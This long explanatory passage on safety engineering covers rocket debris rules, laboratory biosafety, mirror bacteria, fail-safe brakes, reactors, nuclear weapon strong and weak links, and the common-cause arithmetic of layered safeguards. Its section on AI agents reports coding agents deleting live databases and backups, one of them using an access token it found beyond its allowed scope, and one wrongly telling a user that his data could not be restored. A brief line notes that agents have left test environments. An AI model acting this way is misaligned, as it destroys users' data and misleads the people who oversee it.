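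Engineers decide before launch how far the rocket may stray. The safety system must end the flight if the rocket crosses one of these limits, or if tracking fails and the rocket could cross one unseen. Engineers have to allow for the delay between the violation and the end of the flight. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the explosive charges meant to destroy the rocket fired, but it kept tumbling for about 40 seconds before it broke up. Breaking up a rocket also scatters debris, so engineers must avoid limits that would endanger more people than letting the rocket fly on.

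For its early Starship tests, SpaceX also chose a route that would limit the harm from a failure. It launched from Texas and cut off the upper stage's engines just short of orbit, so that the stage would fall into the Indian Ocean between Madagascar and Australia whether or not it still worked. If Starship had failed in orbit, it could have come down almost anywhere along its path. The FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) put the public risk from such a random reentry at 40 to 50 times the limit.

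The waiver gave SpaceX separate risk allowances of 1 in 10,000 for ascent and descent, as orbital missions already had. SpaceX could test nearly everything needed for an orbital flight without risking a random reentry.

### Starship's debris in 2025

The Indian Ocean route could not contain a failure during the climb, when Starship crossed busy Caribbean airspace. On 16 January 2025 the upper stage of Flight 7 exploded there. According to ProPublica, fragments fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey. Some landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands, where they damaged a car, but nobody was hurt.

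Before the Starship launch, the FAA closed some airspace and prepared debris response areas, which air traffic controllers close only if debris threatens to fall outside the airspace already closed. At least 11 aircraft were inside one of these areas when Starship exploded, and they took up to 15 minutes to leave. Controllers kept the area closed for about 86 minutes. An airliner from Madrid with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel while waiting, and its pilot crossed the area to land in Puerto Rico. Aaron Boley, who studies the danger of space objects to aircraft, told ProPublica that 300 grams of debris could destroy an airliner.

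The FAA let SpaceX fly again before the investigation was complete, after confirming that safety systems such as the self-destruct mechanism had worked. It warned pilots of possible debris areas an hour and 40 minutes before Flight 8 on 6 March. Flight 8's upper stage also exploded, while at least five aircraft were in the debris areas. The airspace closure delayed 171 departures and diverted 28 flights, according to FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations*.

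For Flight 9, on 27 May, the FAA extended the airspace closed in advance from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles and required a launch outside peak hours. The investigation of Flight 8 was still open (Via Satellite, 2025). Both stages of Flight 9 blew up, the booster over the Gulf of Mexico and the upper stage over the Indian Ocean. According to the FAA, no debris fell outside the closed area. Controllers diverted one aircraft and held another for 24 minutes. The larger closed area kept nearly all aircraft away from a rocket that was still failing.

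Outsiders cannot easily judge how large the margin was. The US Space Force told ProPublica that it had relied on computer models and had not tracked the debris of Flight 8 in real time. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) reports from a government record that SpaceX used holidaymakers' videos to help trace the debris of one explosion. The FAA withheld information that would show where debris fell. Part 450 requires companies to check their methods against past accidents, but independent researchers cannot repeat the check without the data.

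### The rules in 2026

Regulators had closed more airspace in 2025, but in 2026 they relaxed another protection for aircraft. The casualty limit does not cover people in aircraft. To protect them, companies must define hazard areas that keep an aircraft's chance of being hit by dangerous debris below one in a million. Aircraft may not enter the most dangerous parts of these areas, but some may cross the outer parts. The FAA limited these crossings to 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months until June 2026, when it dropped the limit. The limit had given it 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal air accident in 80 years, according to Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*.

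The old figures imply a risk of about one in 10 million per crossing, if all crossings are equally dangerous. The FAA's *Order JO 1000.45* (2024) gives one in a billion as the usual limit for a single hazard to a flight, so the yearly limit had compensated for a risk per crossing about a hundred times higher. If ten times as many aircraft crossed, the chance of at least one fatal accident in 80 years would rise from 5% to about 40%. The actual risk now depends on the number of launches and the number of aircraft that controllers send through.

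Starship also no longer follows the route that kept its upper stage away from people. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on Flight 14, which ended early because an engine shut down during the climb, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). On Flight 15, in November, SpaceX planned to catch both stages with its launch tower's arms. It sent the booster into the sea instead because of safety concerns, according to Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026). The tower caught the upper stage the next day.

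The limit of 1 in 10,000 is still in force. On 9 November 2026 the FAA proposed three changes to Part 450 that would leave it alone, described in Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026):

- For random reentries, a company could show that the vehicle would break up enough to make several casualties from one event unlikely, instead of calculating the expected casualties of each failure.
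- A company could switch off its flight abort system for one phase of a flight and switch it on again later.
- When engineers set the limits for ending a flight, they would average the expected casualties of flights that the system ends and flights that stray.

The FAA argues that debris from a random reentry spreads so widely that separate pieces are unlikely to hit several people. This argument is reasonable for a vehicle that breaks into small pieces, but it relies on the same debris models that outsiders cannot check. The third change would settle a dispute over how to read the current rule, though an average can meet a limit even when one of the values in it does not. The FAA plans a broader overhaul of launch licensing in 2027.

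### Matching the barrier to the organism

Rocket debris does no more harm once it has landed and cooled, but a microbe that escapes from a laboratory can multiply. Suppose each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, an escape that infects one person leads on average to

total cases = 1/(1 − R)

or 2 cases when R is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak may keep growing until people change their behaviour or become immune. In a simple model the chance of this is 1 − 1/R, or 50% when R is 2. A biologist can therefore limit the harm in two ways, by making an escape less likely and by working with an organism that cannot spread if it does escape.

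Molecular biologists adopted both methods in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume.

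The conference participants agreed to match the level of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while high-risk work needed sealed rooms with air locks. They also recommended using bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and carrier DNA that could not easily move into other bacteria. They advised against some experiments altogether, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

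The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned this into rules in 1976. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals rarely found in nature and died in the bile of the human gut. For one class of experiments, the NIH required host bacteria so weak that fewer than one in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory.

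Researchers then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed or injected the bacteria into mice. The mice rarely became infected, even though the virus itself infects mice easily. Other studies found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could no longer survive for long in the human gut. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978, and within a few years most of these experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

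Asilomar was a kind of staged release. Its strict rules let researchers collect the evidence that later justified weaker ones. It helped that the danger turned out to be small. If it had been large, the same rules would have had to contain a dangerous organism for decades in every laboratory that used it.

### Biosafety levels

Laboratories around the world still match barriers to risk. The American system, which the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published as a manual in 1984, has four biosafety levels.

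| Level | Examples | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Open benches, hand washing |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that creates droplets |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of doors, air that flows into the laboratory |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, filtered exhaust air, treated waste, a shower on leaving |

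The level of containment depends on the work as well as the organism. Growing a large volume of a virus, or spraying it into the air, may need stronger barriers than testing a blood sample for it.

Biosafety levels prescribe equipment and working methods that experts consider sufficient, whereas the launch rules limit expected casualties. Nobody has a good estimate of how often each kind of laboratory leaks, partly because many infections of laboratory workers go unnoticed or unreported. Calculating expected casualties would also require estimating the chance that an escaped organism spreads, which is especially uncertain when researchers have altered the organism.

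### Mirror life

Biological molecules in nature have a particular handedness. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA twists to the right. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of many such molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of them. Nobody can build one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards building one, advised in *Science* against creating a mirror bacterium without strong evidence that it would be safe. They thought such a cell was at least ten years away.

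Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or attack a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. If it could also find food, it might spread through soil, plants, animals and people with little to stop it.

The 38 scientists doubted that either of the barriers used since Asilomar would be enough. Sealed laboratories leak through human error. Biologists could make the first mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, but it might evolve to survive without the nutrient, and anyone who knew how to build it could build a version that didn't need it. It might be impossible to recover from a single escape. Testing whether the bacterium could survive outdoors would risk the same disaster, though researchers can safely test how immune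 cells respond to single mirror molecules.

Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium would thrive, because it could not use most of the sugars and proteins in nature. Scientists who have warned about mirror bacteria reply that ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients without handedness, such as glycerol, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic microbe could make its own food from sunlight and carbon dioxide.

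At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, few scientists defended building a mirror cell, but participants disagreed about which earlier steps to forbid. The main dispute is over a mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins. Mirror proteins could be valuable drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but making the ribosome would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biologist whose group has made mirror enzymes, argued that research on mirror molecules should continue.

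### How containment fails

A barrier may be too small because its designers misjudged what it had to hold back. Before the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, American officials based the danger zone around Bikini Atoll on the bomb designers' estimate that it would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so the error extended that distance by only about 36%, which a modest safety margin would have covered.

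The wind carried radioactive fallout far beyond the reach of the blast. It fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll roughly 100 miles to the east, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate the people there. It also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness, and one died that September. The Americans greatly enlarged the zone for later tests. AI developers who test AI agents in closed computer environments could similarly misjudge how well those environments contain them, and some agents have already left such environments.

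Barriers can also decay. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm in Surrey, England, a few miles from the Pirbright laboratories. A government institute and the vaccine maker Merial worked with the virus there, under the strictest British licence for animal diseases. The laboratories used the same strain that was found on the farm, and it no longer circulated in nature.

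Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the old drains that carried waste water to the site's final treatment plant. Some pipes were cracked, and heavy rain had probably washed the virus into the soil around them. Construction lorries then carried mud from there onto a road near the farm. The disease eventually reached eight farms.

A cracked drain leaks unnoticed until someone inspects it. If a pipe cracks at random, once every ten years on average, and workers repair every crack they find, it leaks about 5% of the time with yearly inspections and about 37% of the time with inspections every ten years. The institute, Merial and the government had known for years that the drains at Pirbright were in poor condition, but they had not agreed on who should pay to replace them.

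## Designs that fail into a safe state

The laboratories at Pirbright kept working while their drains leaked, because a cracked pipe still carries most of its water away. Engineers prefer parts whose failure stops the dangerous process. They distinguish three aims:

- Inherent safety means removing a hazard, or making it too small to matter.
- Fail-safe design keeps the hazard but ensures that a failure leads to a harmless condition, or safe state.
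- Fail-operational design is for systems that have no safe state, such as an aircraft in flight, and so must keep working after a failure.

### Removing the hazard

In June 1974 a temporary bypass pipe burst at a chemical works in Flixborough, England. A cloud of cyclohexane escaped, exploded and killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", that companies should keep smaller amounts of dangerous material instead of relying on equipment and procedures to control it. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Murphy and Ackroyd mainly blame the poor engineering of the bypass, but add that the leak would have done much less harm if the plant had held a smaller amount of flammable liquid, kept it below its boiling point or had its control room further away.

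Methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal in 1984, was an intermediate that the plant made for use in its products and stored for convenience. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the plant could have used it as soon as it was made. The worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of such intermediates.

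Besides keeping less of a dangerous material, engineers can replace it with a safer one, use it in a milder form (cold or diluted, for instance) or simplify the plant. These changes cost least while the plant is still being designed. They can also move a risk elsewhere, as when a smaller stock requires more deliveries by road. Some hazards can't be removed because the technology needs them to work, as a rocket needs fuel.

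### The railway air brake

In 1869 the American engineer George Westinghouse introduced a brake that used compressed air from the locomotive to press brake shoes onto the wheels. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the train could not stop. His automatic brake of 1872 works the other way round:

1. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pipe fills a tank on each carriage.
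2. While the pressure in the pipe stays high, a valve on each carriage keeps the brakes off.
3. To slow down, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The fall in pressure moves the valves, and air from each carriage's own tank pushes the shoes onto the wheels.
4. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the pressure falls in the same way and every carriage brakes.

Suppose a train has 50 hoses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting on a journey. A hose will burst on about one journey in 200. With the first air brake, a burst hose leaves the train without brakes, whereas with the automatic brake it causes an unplanned stop. The failure rate is the same, but the harm per failure is far lower. Unplanned stops still cause delays and cost money, and if there are too many, operators may disable the device, as steamboat engineers did with their safety valves.

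Air brakes can release a parked train if their stored air leaks away. In July 2013 a driver parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few handbrakes to hold it on their own. Firefighters shut down the locomotive to put out a small fire, which stopped its compressor, and the air holding the locomotives' brakes on slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

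### Checking where each failure leads

Engineers look for such gaps with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the American military adopted in the late 1940s. They list every component and every way it can fail, then work out what happens next and what state the whole system ends in. Wherever that state is dangerous, they change the design or add a safeguard. A few lines of an analysis for the automatic brake might look like this:

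| Failure | Effect | End state |
|---|---|---|
| A hose bursts | Pressure in the pipe falls quickly | The train stops |
| The train breaks in two | Pressure falls in both parts | Both parts stop |
| Air leaks out while the train is parked | The brakes lose their force over some hours | The train may roll away |
| Somebody closes a valve in the pipe | Carriages behind the valve do not receive the driver's command | The train may be unable to stop in time |

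In June 1988, a train driver closed a valve on the brake line by mistake while trying to release jammed brakes, and the train later ran into another at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, killing 56 people.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), many companies rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three numbers. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, and so does one rated 2, 5 and 4, although the first might kill people and the second might only annoy them. Severity needs more weight when the technology is powerful. Engineers using FMEA also consider failures one at a time, so they use fault trees to find dangerous combinations. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its possible causes, but neither method covers a failure that nobody has thought of.

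### Reactors that slow down by themselves

In a nuclear reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons that split further atoms. Many reactors have control rods that absorb neutrons and hang from electromagnets above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds.

The physics of the core can also limit the power, without any moving parts. Let k be the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Engineers define reactivity as ρ = (k − 1)/k, so the power rises when ρ is above zero and falls when it is below. Reactivity changes with temperature, roughly as

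ρ = ρ₀ + α × (T − T₀)

Here ρ₀ is the reactivity that a disturbance adds, T₀ is the temperature before it, and α is the change in reactivity per degree. If a disturbance adds 0.002 and α is −0.00002, the reactivity ρ is back to zero once the core is 100 degrees hotter, and the power stops rising. If α is positive, heating adds more reactivity, and the power keeps climbing until something else stops it.

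In the most common reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium. If the water boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and the chain reaction weakens. Hotter fuel also weakens the reaction by capturing more neutrons without splitting.

On 3 April 1986, engineers in Idaho tested whether EBR-II, a small reactor cooled by liquid sodium, would fail safely. They disabled its automatic shutdown and, with the reactor at full power, switched off the main cooling pumps. As the reactor heated up, its core expanded and more neutrons escaped, so the power fell to almost nothing. The reactor was undamaged.

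The Chernobyl reactor exploded just over three weeks later, on 26 April. Graphite slowed its neutrons, while the water mainly carried away heat and absorbed some neutrons. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons but the graphite went on slowing them, so the power rose and made more steam. The operators were running the reactor at low power, where this effect was strongest, with most of the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, graphite sections beneath the absorbing parts of the rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which increased the power there for the first few seconds.

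A reactor still needs cooling after a successful shutdown, so shutdown alone does not make it safe. Its fission products keep decaying and giving off heat, about 6 or 7% of full power at first and 0.5% after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 0.5% is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day. Without cooling, the fuel melts, as it did at Fukushima in 2011.

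### Systems that have to keep working

An airliner cannot stop in the air, so its designers make sure it can keep flying after an engine or a computer fails. If two computers disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but with a third, the system can use the result that two of them agree on.

Suppose each computer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a journey. Two computers that shut down whenever they disagree will do so on about 1 journey in 5,000. That is acceptable on a train, which can stop, but not on an aircraft. Three computers lose their working majority only if at least two fail. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3 × (1/10,000)², or 3 in 100 million. After one computer fails, the aircraft must land before another does.

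Designers can sometimes create a safe state where there was none. The first Apollo lunar flights followed a path that would have swung the spacecraft around the Moon and back to Earth if the engine had failed to start.

### Nuclear weapons: always and never

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use, and it must never explode otherwise. At first, American designers could rely on inherent safety because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) mentions a bomber that crashed near Albuquerque in 1950 with a nuclear bomb aboard. There was no danger of a nuclear explosion because the capsule was not in the bomb.

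Crews might not have time to assemble a weapon after a surprise attack, and nobody could insert a capsule of nuclear material into a missile in flight. So from the late 1950s, American weapons had this material sealed inside, together with the chemical explosive that compresses it.

The explosive in a nuclear weapon has to go off at several points at once to compress the nuclear material properly. A crash or a fire is more likely to set it off at only one point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation releases almost no nuclear energy. Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion* gives the limit as the equivalent of two kilograms of TNT, and reports that a device failed a 1957 test with a yield of 55 tons.

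One-point safety does not prevent a nuclear explosion if an accident activates the weapon's own firing system, which sets off the explosive at all the points needed for one. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. Neither exploded, though one broke apart when it hit the ground. The other came down on its parachute with little damage.

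Weapons of that period relied on switches that held electrical contacts apart. Motors running on the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply closed most of them. Engineers had assumed that an accident would itself make the weapon safe, because a short circuit would turn it into a dud and a fire would melt the solder and break the circuits. Plummer and Greenwood, of Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory responsible for these safety devices, say that some of these assumptions had no technical basis. Later tests showed that damaged wiring and circuit boards behave unpredictably and can carry current to the wrong place.

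Goldsboro also exposed a problem that better wiring could not solve. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one a crew drops on purpose. Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, concluded in a 1969 memo, published in 2013, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

By then the United States had stricter rules. B-52s carrying nuclear weapons had crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, and both accidents scattered radioactive material. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the weapons laboratories, set two limits on the chance of a nuclear explosion before anyone has sent the signal that prepares a weapon for use. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes them:

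- in normal conditions, one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime
- in an accident, one in a million for each weapon exposed to it

The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967. If every warhead had just met the first limit, the chance of any accidental explosion in normal conditions would have been about 3 in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the second limit, the total risk would also have been about 3 in 100,000.

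None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but by the rule of three, that record only excludes a risk above about 9% per accident. To show that the risk is below one in a million, engineers would have to stage 3 million accidents without a nuclear explosion. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) therefore argues that designers have to build safety into a weapon, rather than rely on testing, by using properties that are predictable in any accident, such as melting points.

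### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's engineers surround the parts needed for a nuclear explosion with a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. Energy deliberately sent through the barrier usually has to pass two rugged mechanical switches in series, called strong links. Each switch lets energy through only after it receives its own pattern of pulses, often 24 long. If each pulse can take two forms, there are about 17 million possible patterns, and most strong links lock after one wrong attempt. An accident is therefore very unlikely to produce the right patterns.

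A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode but that fails early in an accident. It is often a capacitor containing material that melts at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang explains the combination with two accidents:

1. A power line falls on a warhead after a transport accident. An ordinary safety switch is broken, but both strong links still work. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million.
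2. A fire breaks out as well. The heat will eventually destroy the strong links, so nobody can rely on those figures any longer. But the weak link melts first, and the weapon can no longer explode.

In a fire, the capacitor has to fail before the strong links do, wherever the fire is hottest. Wolfgang compares them to an ice cream bar and a steel padlock. In the first generation of these devices, from the early 1970s, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could have destroyed a strong link first. The unreliable melting plugs on steamboat boilers had a similar purpose.

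Dividing the task between two strong links also makes testing feasible, as it does with an aircraft's two engines, because each link needs only about 3,000 successful trials instead of 3 million. Engineers still have to justify that the two links fail independently, and lack of space inside a weapon has sometimes forced them to compromise on that independence.

The method's main advantage is that designers need not predict the exact accident. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire. Its five nuclear weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Heat alone makes a weak link fail, so designers who use one don't have to foresee such a combination.

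Weapon designers have an easier task than aircraft designers in one respect: nobody needs a weapon to work after a crash, so a ruined weapon is an acceptable safe state. Even so, as late as 1998 the oldest American weapons had no strong links that required a coded pattern. Strong links also don't protect against a mistaken order, because the weapons would receive the correct signals even if a president ordered an attack because of a false alarm.

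### When the safe state is the wrong one

A fail-safe design depends on somebody choosing the right safe state in advance. When the power fails, a fire exit should unlock so that people can escape, but the door to a laboratory holding dangerous microbes should stay shut.

In November 1972 the crew of a Japanese night train discovered a fire while passing through the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. They stopped at once, as the rules required. Smoke filled the tunnel, and 30 people died. The railway later told crews to drive burning trains out of tunnels before stopping.

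After a collision, a self-driving car can either stay where it is or pull over. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and moved the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but not when a person is under the car.

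### AI agents on live systems

Stopping an AI agent may not leave a system in a safe state. The agent can do nothing more once it stops, but it may already have done half a job. Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer who runs online courses, describes such a case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his blog, alexeyondata.

On 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website. He let it run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud computers and databases and keeps a list of them in a file. Grigorev had left this file on his old laptop, so Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

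He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old laptop for comparison. When the agent unpacked the archive, it replaced the new file with the old one, which listed the real system. The agent then told Terraform to destroy everything listed in the file. This deleted a live course platform with two and a half years of student work, along with its automatic backups. As with Viking 1, the operation had removed the usual means of repair. Amazon, whose cloud he used, found a copy that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

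Database transactions partly solve the problem of half-finished work. To move money between accounts, a program subtracts a sum from one and adds it to the other. If it groups the two steps into a transaction, the database applies both or neither, even if the computer crashes in between. An agent that works inside one transaction therefore has a safe state to return to. But no single transaction covers a job that spans several companies' services, so somebody has to plan how to reverse each step.

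Narrow permissions limit what an agent can damage. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It made the deletion to try to solve an unrelated problem. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

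Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database and later recovered it. The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the user's account. On Railway's website, users could undo a deletion for 48 hours, but a deletion command that a program sent directly took effect at once.

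A weapon designer would recognise both faults. A strong link is useless if there is another way through the barrier, and a coded signal protects only while the code is out of reach. A fire or crash cannot read a code stored on a disk, but an agent that searches a computer may well find a password there.

In July 2025 an agent from the programming service Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an American investor. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was then using the same database for testing and live data. The company has since separated the two, and its agent now connects to a development database by default, according to Replit. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged that claim.

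A separate test copy may still contain links to the original files. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, while clearing such a copy, had followed 614 folders that were links to his working files and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) bases its account on his Reddit post, which is no longer online. Ten earlier tasks had gone well, but with a uniform prior on the failure rate, ten successes still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next task will fail.

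We can't tell from such stories how often agents fail. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security software, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The cause can also be disputed. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites a press report that an Amazon outage in December 2025 followed changes made by the company's own AI tool. Amazon attributes the outage to user error. When a Swedish broadcaster lost the edited season of a reality show in 2026, there were rumours that an AI agent was responsible, but the broadcaster blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*.

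After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs (*Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). How much a delay helps depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake. Suppose the chance of noticing is the same in every hour. If people take 6 hours on average to notice that a busy database is missing, the chance that nobody notices within 48 hours is e^(−48/6), or about 1 in 3,000. If they take 30 days on average to notice that an old archive is missing, the chance is 94%.

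Rarely used data need backups that are kept much longer and that the agent cannot delete. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. He had never fully tested whether he could recover his data, so a program now restores the latest backup every night and checks that the database works.

Grigorev also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews every plan and runs it himself. Human approval is a weaker safeguard if people give it out of habit. Grigorev had seen the agent's message that it was about to destroy the resources through Terraform, but he let it continue because the reasoning looked logical. An engineer at Amazon told Nolan that some colleagues rely on AI so much that they have stopped reviewing its code.

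Backups cannot undo some actions. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, restoring the sender's computer will not bring the file back. A person has to check such actions before the agent takes them, and people will check more carefully if the agent asks only about steps they cannot reverse.

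## Several safeguards at once, and why they fail together

After losing his database, Grigorev adopted several precautions instead of relying on one. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means putting safeguards in series so that each can stop a failure that got past the earlier ones.

Nuclear engineers have worked out the idea in most detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1996) divides a plant's safeguards into five levels.

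| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and return to normal | Monitoring and control systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
| 4 | Contain a severe accident | Extra equipment and procedures to limit a release |
| 5 | Protect the public after a release | Emergency response outside the plant |

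Early plants had roughly the first three levels. Engineers added measures for severe accidents later, largely after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left normal conditions. It also warns operators not to keep running a plant with one level missing just because the others still work.

The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not weaken the next, but engineers cannot always arrange this. If the steel vessel around a reactor core suddenly burst, for instance, the later levels might not be enough, so engineers rely on better materials, larger margins and regular inspections to prevent this kind of failure.

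### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years, and each of three safeguards fails once in 100 demands. If the safeguards fail independently, then

accident rate = 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100

or one accident in 10 million years. Three fairly ordinary safeguards appear to make the plant extremely safe.

Now suppose that 5% of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable all three at once. Such a common-cause failure happens on 0.05 × 1/100 of demands, or one in 2,000. The plant then has an accident about once in 20,000 years, 500 times as often.

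Engineers call this 5% the beta factor. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit it to K. N. Fleming in 1975 and define it as

β = rate of failures from shared causes ÷ rate of all failures of one safeguard

If faults occur at a rate f, and each of n safeguards fails with probability q when needed, the accident rate is approximately

f × ([(1 − β) × q]^n + β × q)

Every added safeguard shrinks the first term in the brackets but leaves the second unchanged. The table gives the average time between accidents in the example.

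| Safeguards | No shared causes | β = 1% | β = 5% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 100,000 years | 51,000 years | 17,000 years | 9,300 years |
| 3 | 10 million years | 99,000 years | 20,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 4 | 1 billion years | 100,000 years | 20,000 years | 10,000 years |

With a beta factor of 5%, a fourth safeguard makes almost no difference. Reducing the beta factor to 1% makes accidents five times rarer.

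To reduce the risk of safeguards failing together, engineers look for coupling factors, features that expose several safeguards to the same cause of failure, such as a shared design, program, maintenance crew or room. Engineers can place the safeguards further apart, use different kinds of equipment or simplify the system so that hidden connections are easier to find.

Even a testing schedule can make safeguards more likely to fail together. A hidden fault is most likely to be present just before a test, so safeguards tested on the same day are all least reliable at the same time. If faults arise at a constant rate, testing three safeguards on the same day doubles the chance that all three are out of order at once, compared with testing them on unrelated dates.

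The beta factor is often a rough judgement. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a 37-question checklist that gives values of 0.5% to 5% for control units and 1% to 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and the scores look arbitrary. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, which is too pessimistic if the cause disables only two of three. Fleming's model was meant for identical equipment, so it only loosely fits a nuclear plant's five very different levels.

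### How aviation regulators treat shared causes

Aviation regulators allow a failure to be more or less likely depending on how much harm it would do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance for makers of large aircraft that the agency revised in August 2024, sets these approximate limits:

| Effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: some discomfort or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
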